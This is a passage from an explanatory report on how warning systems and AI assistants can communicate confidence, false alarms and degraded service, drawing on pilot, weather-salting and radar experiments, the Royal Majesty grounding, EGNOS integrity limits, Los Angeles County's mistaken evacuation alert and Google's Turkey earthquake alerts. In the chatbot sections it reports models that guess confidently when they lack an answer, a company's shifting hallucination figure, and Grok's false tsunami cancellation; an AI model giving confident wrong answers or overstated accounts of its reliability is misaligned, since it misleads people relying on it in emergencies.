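The hotel announcement tells every guest that thick smoke in stair B is a sign the advice is wrong. Guests hear the same words whether the system has several fresh sensor readings that the stair is clear or only one weak reading. If the system can estimate how likely its advice is to be right, it could give guests that estimate too. Whether this helps depends on how good the estimate is and how people respond to it.

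### Why "right 90% of the time" is not enough

Suppose that 90 of every 100 directions a navigation app gives during a wildfire are right, and its makers publish that figure. Of every 100 directions, 80 are for roads well away from the fire, and 98% of those are right. The other 20 are for roads near the fire, and only 58% of those are right.

A driver who knows only the overall figure has no reason to trust any of the 100 directions more than another. If following a wrong direction does 8 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 2, as in the earlier example, she should follow any direction that is more than 80% likely to be right. The overall figure is above that, so she follows all 100, which results in 80 units of harm. If the app displayed its confidence in each direction, she would follow the 80 good ones and reject the 20 doubtful ones. This would reduce the harm to 36 units, even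 though the app would be no more accurate.

The display helps her only because the two kinds of direction fall on opposite sides of her threshold. If her threshold were 20%, the display would not change what she should do.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and judged more accurately how often the aid was right.

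Pilots who saw the updates were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work. This is slightly different from noticing that the aid was wrong, because the evidence came from the aircraft's behavior. A low confidence reading may have made pilots readier to believe that evidence.

To be useful, a confidence figure must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the advice proves right. If an app marks 100 directions "60%," about 60 of them should be right. The figure must also differ between good and bad advice. If 90% of an app's directions are right, marking every one "90%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a driver judge the direction she has just been given. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores had this problem, since they were almost as high for wrong advice as for right advice.

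Calibration is also hard to check without a long record. If an app labels 20 directions as 90% likely to be correct, but its true accuracy is 75%, it still has about a one in eleven chance of getting at least 18 right and looking well calibrated. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but the developers of an evacuation app may wait years for enough fires to test its calibration.

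### Salting the roads

Weather is therefore a good subject for testing whether ordinary people can use such figures. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a University of Washington thesis supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, LeClerc (2014) had students run an imaginary road-maintenance company. Each night they either spent $1,000 on salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Over many nights, salting pays if the chance of freezing is at least 17%, because $1,000 is about 17% of $6,000.

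All the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this." Others saw a recommendation from a computer aid that applied the 17% rule perfectly. The table covers the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The second column shows how much more their choices cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices.

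| Added to the temperature | Extra cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance) | Failed to salt (17–23% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Both ways of stating the chance led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone. The advice did not, although following it every night would have prevented every mistake. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the 17% rule to some students and the long-run benefit of following the advice to others. Neither explanation improved students' overall results.

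However, stating the chance made no significant difference among the 134 students who began with the less accurate forecasts. Those students also rated the more accurate forecasts as less trustworthy when they later received them, so a system that starts out inaccurate may have trouble regaining people's trust even when it states the chances honestly.

A third experiment combined advice with a stated chance. Students who saw both made choices that cost an average of $1,034 a night when the chance was a percentage and $1,054 when it was a frequency, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, so a standing order to salt would have cost less than any group's choices if students had obeyed it. People can use probabilities, but a designer who can count on obedience may not need to provide them.

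### False alarms and misses

Few designers can count on people to obey an alarm, partly because alarms are so often false. False alarms make people less willing to act when the alarm sounds. If it misses a real danger, people also have reason to stop treating its silence as a sign of safety. Making an alarm less sensitive causes fewer false alarms but more misses.

LeClerc tested this trade-off in another version of the salting game, with 354 students in the analysis. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of 60 nights. The penalty was lower, at $5,000, so salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. The aid recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance, depending on the group. The fourth and sixth columns of the table are calculated from LeClerc's counts. The last column compares students' choices with those of students who had no aid, and a score of 1 means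 that the advice had no influence.

| Aid recommends salt at | Nights recommended | False alarms | Froze when recommended | Freezes missed | Froze when silent | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 32% | 0 | 0% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 36% | 2 | 13% | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 40% | 6 | 20% | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 47% | 11 | 24% | 1.00 |

Nine extra false alarms in 60 nights, the difference between the first two rows, removed most of the aid's influence. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. They considered the effect significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

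The aid in the bottom row had the fewest false alarms but no influence, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. The temperature fell to freezing on 24% of the nights when it made no recommendation. Salting was worthwhile at a 20% chance of freezing, so students would have done better to salt on those nights too. Yet their average trust rating for this aid was slightly higher than for the other three. Someone who set an alarm's sensitivity by surveying users could easily choose the wrong setting.

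Adding the percentage chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the aid set at 20%, adding the percentage raised the influence of the advice from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average cost from $1,050 a night to $991. Reducing false alarms by moving the setting from 20% to 30%, without stating the chance, made no significant difference to influence or cost.

All four aids were wrong more often than right when they recommended salt, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to an alarm that is rarely false. This limitation matters less for tornadoes, because about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States.

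### What tornado warnings show

The field evidence on those warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using records that began in 1986. It concluded that a higher recent local false-alarm rate significantly increases deaths and injuries, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The newspaper also quotes the Alabama meteorologist James Spann, who has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of the warnings around Birmingham were false. But the surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect* contradicted earlier research suggesting that false alarms make the public complacent.

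A result from Trainor and colleagues (2015) may help to reconcile the two. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to tornado warnings, but not what they thought the rate was. People may therefore become slower to act after repeated false alarms without keeping count of them, in which case surveys of perceived accuracy would miss much of the effect. Alternatively, places with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having more mobile homes, that affects both behavior and casualties.

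People sometimes notice when a warning system is unreliable. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, evacuation sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that at the next siren "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real." The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else had come.

A false alarm can come from a malfunctioning siren or from a warning about a storm that could have struck but didn't. LeClerc cites research in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognize the cause, and a review of hurricane studies in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to do so again. An agency can therefore limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining afterward what went wrong, or why the warning was reasonable even though nothing happened.

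The absence of an alert gets less attention than alerts do. Reducing false alarms may persuade more people to shelter when they receive a tornado warning, but it also leaves more tornadoes without a warning. This increases the risk to someone who goes to bed during a storm because her phone is quiet. A weather app could help by showing the current chance of a tornado even when it is too low for an alert.

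### Alarms with several levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so its designer has to pick one level of risk at which everyone should act. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each for a different chance of danger. The four aids in LeClerc's game all drew on the same 60 nights, so subtracting their counts gives the record of a single alarm with five levels. That record shows how much information about risk an ordinary alarm leaves out.

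| Stated chance of freezing | Nights | Freezes | How often it froze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–19% | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 30–39% | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 40% or more | 15 | 7 | 47% |

The aid set at 20% gave the same recommendation on all 45 nights in the last three rows, although freezing was much more likely on some of them. With five levels, a company facing a $2,500 penalty could wait for the top level, while one facing a $10,000 penalty could salt from the second level up. In a wildfire, a nursing home that needs three hours to load its residents could leave at a level where a healthy couple with a car might only pack.

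Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested something close to a likelihood alarm. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether each image contained an enemy target. A detection aid showed its confidence that a target was present as a yellow bar for 25%, an orange bar for 50% or a red bar for 75%. These figures were accurate, as targets appeared in 25%, 50% and 75% of the corresponding images.

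Students followed the bars closely. With clear images, they reported a target 34% of the time when the bar was yellow, 52% when it was orange and 77% when it was red. But they also reported more targets that weren't there. When the bar was red and the image had no target, students reported one 63% of the time with clear images and 81% with poor ones, compared with 36% and 57% without the aid.

Spain and Bliss compare people's tendency to go along with the top alert level to automation bias, though some of it is sensible. If three-quarters of the images marked red contain a target, a person who is unsure should usually report one, even though they will sometimes be wrong. Designers should still expect people to examine the evidence less critically when the system shows its top level, and should reserve that level for cases where mistaken action is tolerable.

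Some students heard that the aid was an advanced "expert" system, while others heard that it was obsolete. When the images were poor, the first group reported more targets at the orange and red levels, even though both groups saw the same percentages on the screen. An impressive label can change how people interpret a number, which is another reason to be careful about labeling a robot "Emergency Guide".

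Each level also needs its own action, or people have to decide for themselves what to do. *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, another University of Washington study, suggests that stated probabilities can help with decisions that have more than one threshold. Three levels that mean "pack," "leave if you need extra time" and "leave now" would probably serve most households better than a color scale with ten shades.

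### When chatbots hedge

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is useful only if the chatbot attaches it to a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, only a third of its hedged answers are right, and a reader who sees a hedge should look elsewhere. If it hedges on half its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, about 76% of its hedged answers are right. That is only four points below its overall accuracy, so the hedge will rarely change what she does.

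A hedge does harm when it casts doubt on the action, as in "I'm not sure, but you may want to call an ambulance." A better wording is "I can't tell whether this is a heart attack, so call an ambulance now," which limits the doubt to the diagnosis and makes it a reason to act.

A chatbot can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. At its launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is roughly how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

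These rates now differ widely between leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. On an updated version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at the start of November, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be less reliable when it gives a definite answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the updated test, with 68% of its answers right. The test's net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable's score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions. Fable's definite answers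 were therefore right about three times in four, compared with more than nine times in ten for Carbon's.

Whether Fable or Carbon is better in an emergency depends on what happens to people who get no answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable would give about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. "I don't know" delays a patient by a few minutes if there is a nurse on the phone line, but it may be much worse for someone alone on a mountain with no signal and only a chatbot stored on his phone.

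Most people asking about a fire or a rash will use a chatbot that can search the web, so these rates do not measure how often it would mislead them. Companies' own overall figures are not a safe guide either. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. Both are far below Artificial Analysis's 51%, and differences in questions and definitions can produce gaps of that size. A reader who has seen only the 2% figure will expect far too much of the model's answer when she asks a question it cannot answer.

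People also tend to assume that fluent answers are knowledgeable. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to an AI that was nearly always wrong more than doubled people's confidence. A model that declined those questions would have prevented the problem more reliably than one that hedged its answers.

### Whether uncertainty makes people wait

Emergency managers have a good reason to dislike all this. People already delay, and a message that admits doubt gives them another excuse.

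LeClerc's first experiment lends this some support. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. Those who described using a percentage cutoff put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the level at which salting was worth its cost. Only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage reported comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Students who saw both a percentage and advice still failed to salt about as often as those who saw neither.

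At higher chances the pattern reversed. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right choice under both the accurate and the less accurate forecasts. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw a stated chance salted on 72% of nights, up from 64%, while those who had to guess the chance salted on 58%, down from 63%.

The danger is mainly with low probabilities. Many people hear "20%" as "probably not." A student who ignored a 20% chance of ice lost only $200 on average, since the expected penalty was $1,200 and the salt cost $1,000, but a family that ignores a 20% chance of fire reaching the house could lose everything.

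Comparing a small risk with the risk under ordinary conditions can show people how serious it is. LeClerc gives the example of smoking. By one estimate, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which seems minor until one learns that a nonsmoker's is 0.22%. Research on health decisions suggests that such comparisons lead people to take precautions, including some who don't need to. Unneeded precautions may be acceptable for an evacuation route but may not be for an order to leave a hospital, because moving patients is itself dangerous.

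The pilots who saw updated confidence had no time to hesitate, and their aircraft stalled less often. But they were trained professionals who had to respond to the ice in some way, whereas a person at home can stay put. The objection about hesitation is strongest for the decision whether to leave at all, and a designer can address it by stating the action firmly and giving the odds as the reason for it.

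### A night by the river

Suppose the only road out of a woman's street runs beside a river. It has rained all day, and at eight in the evening she asks her phone's assistant whether to stay the night. A vague hedge would read, "Flooding is possible in your area. I'm not certain, so please stay alert and use your judgment."

She could get the same hedged reply on any wet evening. Suppose being trapped by the water would be 50 times as bad for her as spending a night in a motel. She should then leave if the chance of flooding is above 1 in 50. In one rainy season, the chance is 1 in 5 on one night and 1 in 500 on thirty others, and she can't tell from the hedge which kind of night it is.

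| What she does that season | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leaves on all 31 nights | 31 |
| Stays on all 31 nights | 13 |
| Leaves only when the chance is above 1 in 50 | 4 |

On the dangerous night, a better message would be, "Leave by 10 pm. There is about a 1 in 5 chance that the river will cover Quay Road, your only way out, before morning. The risk is high enough to justify leaving, even though the road will probably stay dry." On the other nights, it would be, "You can stay tonight. The chance of flooding is about 1 in 500. Leave if an update puts it above 1 in 50."

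The first message gives the action before the number and explains why a 1 in 5 chance is enough to act on, which few of LeClerc's students worked out for themselves. It also prepares her for a false alarm. If she comes home to a dry road, as she will four times out of five, the message wasn't wrong, and she has less reason to ignore the next one. The second message also makes her safer if no further message arrives, because she knows what would change the advice.

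She can also disagree with it sensibly. If she depends on an oxygen machine, being trapped would be far worse for her than 50 units, and she might leave at 1 in 200. She might stay at 1 in 5 if she knows a footpath over the hill. The assistant still needs a sound estimate, and a "1 in 5" based on old river readings is of little use to her.

### What researchers have not tried on frightened people

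Nobody in these experiments was afraid. LeClerc's students, who were about 19 on average, stood to win around $5 to $10. Spain and Bliss's students earned course credit, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were flight instructors.

The students also had a lot of practice. LeClerc's students made 60 or 120 decisions and found out after each one whether the temperature had fallen to freezing, so they could learn from experience what a 20% chance meant. Someone who hears "1 in 5" as a wildfire approaches has probably never made that decision before and will make it only once. The game's percentages were also accurate by design. It is not known whether frightened people would notice that a system's figures were badly inflated, or how many emergencies it would take.

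Numbers may get lost when people pass a warning on. People who mill repeat warnings to each other, and "leave by ten, there's a 1 in 5 chance of flooding" could reach the third neighbor as "they don't think it'll flood." Researchers could test this easily, without frightening anyone, by having people relay a message and checking which parts reach the last person. Testing the rest would take something like the staged fire in Georgia, with a robot that displays a confidence of 60% to some volunteers and 95% to others while it points down the hallway. If the volunteers again look only at the robot's arms, calibrating the number won't help them.

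## How to signal that the system has degraded

Suppose debris knocks out the river gauge upstream of Quay Road at noon. The woman's phone assistant keeps using the noon reading, and at eight in the evening it puts the chance of flooding at 1 in 500. That figure is worthless because the reading is eight hours old, but it looks the same on her screen as the figures she can trust on most nights.

An AI assistant has degraded when a loss of quality in its inputs, model or connection makes its advice less reliable than usual. Degradation is easy to confuse with uncertainty. When the gauges work but the rain is hard to predict, a well-calibrated assistant can express its uncertainty as a middling probability. But if a gauge has failed, the assistant may report almost no uncertainty, because it calculates its confidence from the same outdated reading as its forecast.

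### Failures that look like normal service

| What has gone wrong | Example | Why the advice still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | An app plans a route with an hour-old fire map | The route is right for the fire as it was an hour ago |
| A lost sensor | The smoke detector in stair B fails | The software may treat a missing signal as "no smoke" |
| A lost connection | A phone goes out of range | The last instruction stays on the screen |
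| Use outside the area or conditions the system was built for | A model trained on grass fires plans routes around a forest fire | The model gives an answer for any fire |

Ordinary monitoring often misses such failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify were silent. The true share could well be higher, since a failure that nobody notices never becomes a public incident. Companies typically monitor a service's error rate, its speed and whether it is running. A chatbot that answers from yesterday's evacuation order passes all three checks, because it replies quickly and without an error message. The paper recommends also monitoring how old the retrieved information is.

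### How the Royal Majesty drifted off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west.

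The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. But the display was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected the external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant and plotted the ship's position every hour using coordinates from the GPS, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

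The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had expected a failed receiver to send blanks and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The hourly plots agreed with the autopilot because they came from the same GPS.

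The ship drifted sideways at only about half a knot, so the radar map didn't jump on the screen. Earlier GPS failures had made the map jump and had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, which probably taught the officers that a steady map meant the GPS was working.

On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 nautical miles to the west. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy, but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track." The officer did nothing when lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, or when they later reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 p.m., more than 33 hours after it lost the satellite signal. Nobody was hurt, but the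 accident cost about $7 million.

When the ship grounded, a second radio navigation receiver on the bridge was showing its correct position. The NTSB recommended that navigation systems compare independent receivers and alert the crew when their positions differ. It also wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silences them by hand. Such an alarm would have alerted the crew to this failure within the first hour or so, although crews soon learn to silence an alarm that sounds at every brief loss of signal. A warning that stays on the main display until the fault is fixed would still be visible after someone silenced the alarm.

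### How satellite navigation limits unflagged errors

Aviation authorities set numerical limits for integrity, which is a system's ability to warn users in time when they should not use it. The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the European Union's space agency (EUSPA), explains how integrity works in EGNOS, a European service that corrects GPS signals and checks them for faults.

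A network of ground stations monitors the GPS satellites and sends aircraft corrections, along with bounds on the errors that remain. The aircraft's receiver can't measure its own true error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error is extremely unlikely to exceed. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the maneuver. If the protection level is larger, the pilot must not use the system for that maneuver, even though the displayed position may be accurate.

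Whether a pilot can use the system depends on the maneuver. With a horizontal protection level of 60 meters, a pilot could not use it for a precision approach, where the limit is 40 meters, but could use it for a simpler approach with a limit of 556 meters. The table gives the international requirements for approaches to a runway.

| Type of approach | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Permitted risk of an unflagged error |
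|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-precision | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| With vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Category I precision | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The time to alert runs from the moment the error exceeds its limit to the moment the user's equipment shows the warning. It can be up to five minutes over an ocean but only six seconds in a precision approach, during which an airliner flying at 70 meters a second covers 420 meters. Renazé, Bourga and colleagues report in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* that EGNOS may use 5.2 of those seconds to detect the fault and deliver the alert, which leaves 0.8 for the user's display. Waiting for the next measurement can take up to one second.

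The permitted risk covers only errors that exceed the alert limit without a timely warning. Interruptions have a separate limit, which EGNOS does not meet. Even in the core of EGNOS's coverage area, EUSPA promises only to keep the risk of losing the service during a precision approach below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, about 12 times the international limit. Authorities may still approve its use if they take precautions. They can be more lenient about interruptions than about unflagged errors because a pilot who loses guidance can usually climb away and try again. Someone on a smoky staircase may not have that option, so withdrawing guidance there is safe only if people have something to fall back on.

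### What carries over to learned models

EGNOS can put a limit on its errors because its engineers know the main sources of error and its ground stations check the satellites continuously. Nobody has a comparable way to check a chatbot's advice about chest pain while it is giving it. Testing beforehand can't replace such a check. To be 95% confident that a model makes fewer than 2 dangerous errors in 10 million answers, developers would need to run about 15 million test cases that resemble real emergencies without finding a single dangerous error.

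*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows that models can look equally accurate and well calibrated, yet behave very differently once conditions change. It proves that no monitor that sees only a model's predictions can detect this kind of failure better than chance, so engineers would have to examine the model's internal structure to detect it.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method for detecting, without knowing the right answers, when a change in the data is making a model worse, and tests it on medical records and images. The method is guaranteed to work only under certain assumptions about how the data change. A fire unlike any on record might break those assumptions when people most need the warning.

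A designer therefore can't give a learned model an aircraft-style limit on wrong answers, but can set limits on its inputs. An evacuation app can stop recommending routes when its fire map is too old, when too few sensors are reporting, or when it doesn't receive road closures for the user's county. EUSPA publishes maps of where EGNOS users can count on a given level of service and has updated them, according to Inside GNSS's *EGNOS Safety of Life Updates*. The app's makers could publish a similar map. These measures would not detect errors in how the model reasons from accurate data.

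*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends that designers specify for each such condition what signal to watch, what value counts as a failure, what the system must do about it and by when, and who confirms or resolves the problem. The deadline is easy to overlook, but a warning about an outdated map comes too late if the driver has already made the turn.

### Working out when a route expires

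Suppose the driver is at her junction at 4:20 p.m. with a fire map from 4:00, and the fire can spread at up to 3 kilometers an hour in this weather. In 20 minutes it could have advanced 3 × 20/60 = 1 kilometer. Any route within 1 kilometer of the mapped edge is unsafe to recommend because it may already be on fire. That kilometer works like a protection level, and the route's distance from the mapped edge works like an alert limit.

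The driver also needs time to get past the fire. If she takes 15 minutes to clear the closest stretch of road, the fire could advance another 750 meters, so the route has to be at least 1.75 kilometers from the mapped edge. The app can use the same calculation to set an expiry time.

| Route's closest distance to the mapped edge | Earliest the fire could reach it | Last safe time to take it | What the app should do at 4:20 |
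|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4:20 | 4:05 | Withhold it |
| 1.5 km | 4:30 | 4:15 | Withhold it |
| 2.5 km | 4:50 | 4:35 | Offer it until 4:35 |
| 4 km | 5:20 | 5:05 | Offer it until 5:05 |

If a newer map from 4:30 shows that the fire has not moved, the route in the third row stays good until 5:05.

The calculation has to use the fire's fastest credible speed, not its average. If rising wind could drive the fire at 6 kilometers an hour, a 20-minute-old map needs a 2-kilometer margin, plus more for the driver's travel time. This calculation ignores embers, which can start new fires well ahead of the main one.

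A cautious margin can rule out every road. With an hour-old map, the app would have to reject any road within 3 kilometers of the fire, and a small town may have none farther away. A route that is unsafe to recommend may still be better than staying, as the threshold rule showed for advice that is probably wrong. When every road is ruled out, the app should stop presenting any route as safe and show the driver the information it has: "No road is confirmed clear. At 4:00, Highway 9 was the farthest from the fire."

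### Withdrawing advice without a network

The phone should store the expiry time along with the route. If fire destroys the cell tower, no message withdrawing the route can reach the driver, but her phone can still use its clock to show that the route has expired. Satellite positioning also works without a cell signal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly requires robots' essential protections to keep working when remote services fail.

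Suppose the Mill Road route is 2.5 kilometers from the mapped edge of the fire and Highway 9 is 4 kilometers from it. At 4:35 the arrow toward Mill Road should disappear rather than turn gray. Drivers might still follow a gray arrow, or miss the change, as the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked a warning in small letters on the display they were using. A spoken message should explain the change and repeat until the driver acknowledges it: "Mill Road route withdrawn. The fire map is too old. If you haven't turned, take Highway 9. If you're already on Mill Road, keep going unless you see fire ahead."

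Drivers already on the road need a separate instruction because the app allowed them 15 minutes to get through. A message that says only "route withdrawn" might make them turn around and spend longer near the fire.

The Highway 9 recommendation also expires, at 5:05. After that, a phone with no connection can only show the old map with its timestamp in large type and direct the driver to sources that don't depend on the app, such as local radio, road signs and officers at junctions. The app should give her that instruction before she loses the signal.

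### An evacuation warning for ten million people

Expiry times don't help with advice that was wrong from the start. At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, with several large wildfires burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire. It was meant for part of the San Fernando Valley but went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million residents.

Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) attributes the alerting error in the Kenneth Fire to a failure in software from the company Genasys. County staff had selected the right area, but its outline never reached the federal channel that passes alerts to phone networks, and the software did not warn them that the outline was missing. Genasys suspected a network disruption but could not reproduce the error. The county's later review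 of its fire alerts left the incident out, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

Software that loses an alert's target area has no safe default, because warning the whole county frightens millions of people who are in no danger from the fire, while warning no one leaves the people beside it without an alert. It should stop and prompt the sender, who can decide in seconds. Genasys has since added a check that flags an alert with no target area before it goes out, as CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* (2025) reports. A further check could show the sender the area that the federal channel received, in case the outline is lost after sending.

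The alert's wording removed people's last chance to catch the error. The Los Angeles Times' *After millions got false fire warnings* reports that the message announced an evacuation warning "has been issued in your area," which could mean wherever the reader was. If the text had named the place, residents could have seen that the warning was for somewhere else, even though the software had lost the outline of the warning area.

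Even a 90-character alert can include a place and time: "Kenneth Fire, San Fernando Valley: be ready to leave. 3:56 pm Jan 9. LA County." A 360-character alert could also list the roads that bound the danger area and include the text, "If you are outside this area, this warning is not for you. Other fires may have their own warnings."

Federal regulators have also given phone companies until December 2026 to include a link to a map that shows the emergency and the user's location. Such a map would have helped many people that afternoon, but only if it did not depend on the outline the software had lost. The place name in the text is still useful as a second source.

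### Taking back wrong advice

County staff canceled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds. But Los Angeles County (2025) explained in a letter to Garcia that canceling only stops an alert from reaching more phones. People who had already received it did not learn of the error until a corrected message followed about 20 minutes later. In aviation, the time to alert runs until the user sees the warning, so by that standard the county's time to alert was closer to 20 minutes than to three.

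The follow-up told people to "disregard" the alert, according to CBS News, and the county says it explained that the alert did not apply outside the Kenneth Fire area. A correction like this needs to tell most of the county that the warning was a mistake, but also tell people near the fire that it still stands. If people near the fire read only "disregard," they may stop preparing to leave. A fuller correction might read, "LA County, Jan 9, 4:05 pm. CORRECTION to 3:56 pm evacuation warning: it is only for people near the Kenneth Fire in the San Fernando Valley. If you are there, still be ready to leave. Everyone else received it by mistake. Check the county map for other fires."

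A correction has to go to everyone who received the error, not just the area the original was meant for. It should also identify the message it corrects, because old alerts can reappear. For days afterwards, some phones in Los Angeles received alerts that were no longer active. The county was told that cell equipment had stored them and sent them when the power returned. Garcia's report instead attributes them to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. A unique identifier would let a phone discard a repeat automatically, and a time in the text lets people see that the alert is older than the correction. The county now puts the date and time in its messages.

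Like a warning, a cancellation can be wrong, as Grok's false tsunami cancellation was. Agencies should therefore check a cancellation at least as carefully as the original warning, and correct a wrong cancellation with the loudest alert they have.

### When a quiet phone looks like safety

Government Technology's *Congress Members Probing L.A. County's Faulty Emergency Alert System* reports that late warnings were blamed for deaths in another Los Angeles fire, the Eaton fire, the same week as the false alert. When a warning is late or missing, people have no message to question.

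Google's earthquake alerts failed this way in Turkey on February 6, 2023. The system detects shaking with the motion sensors in Android phones and warns people farther away before the strongest shaking reaches them. It estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, but the earthquake was magnitude 7.8 and released more than 20,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that only 469 of the most serious alerts went out, although ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety.

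About half a million people received a milder alert, intended for light shaking. That alert does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, and the earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when many people were asleep. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later in the day. No one knows how many of them a louder alert would have saved, since 35 seconds is little time to wake up and leave an apartment building.

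During the earthquake in Turkey, Google's alert system was running and sending messages, so a monitor that checked only whether it was doing so would have found nothing wrong. Google's researchers blamed the limits of the detection algorithm. When they ran a revised version on the same earthquake, it produced 10 million serious alerts. That is encouraging, but they had revised the algorithm knowing what it had missed. Google had earlier told the BBC that the system "performed well," and more than two years passed before the details came out. Until then, people in Turkey had no way to know how little they could infer from not getting an alert.

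The system has since worked in at least some strong earthquakes. Harvard EPS (2026) describes videos from Venezuela in June 2026 that show phones sounding alerts and people rushing outside before the worst shaking, but these videos can't show how many phones gave no alert.

One remedy is to send the loud alert on weaker evidence. In a Google study reported by 9to5Google, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. This suggests people would tolerate some more false alarms, although repeated ones could make them slower to respond.

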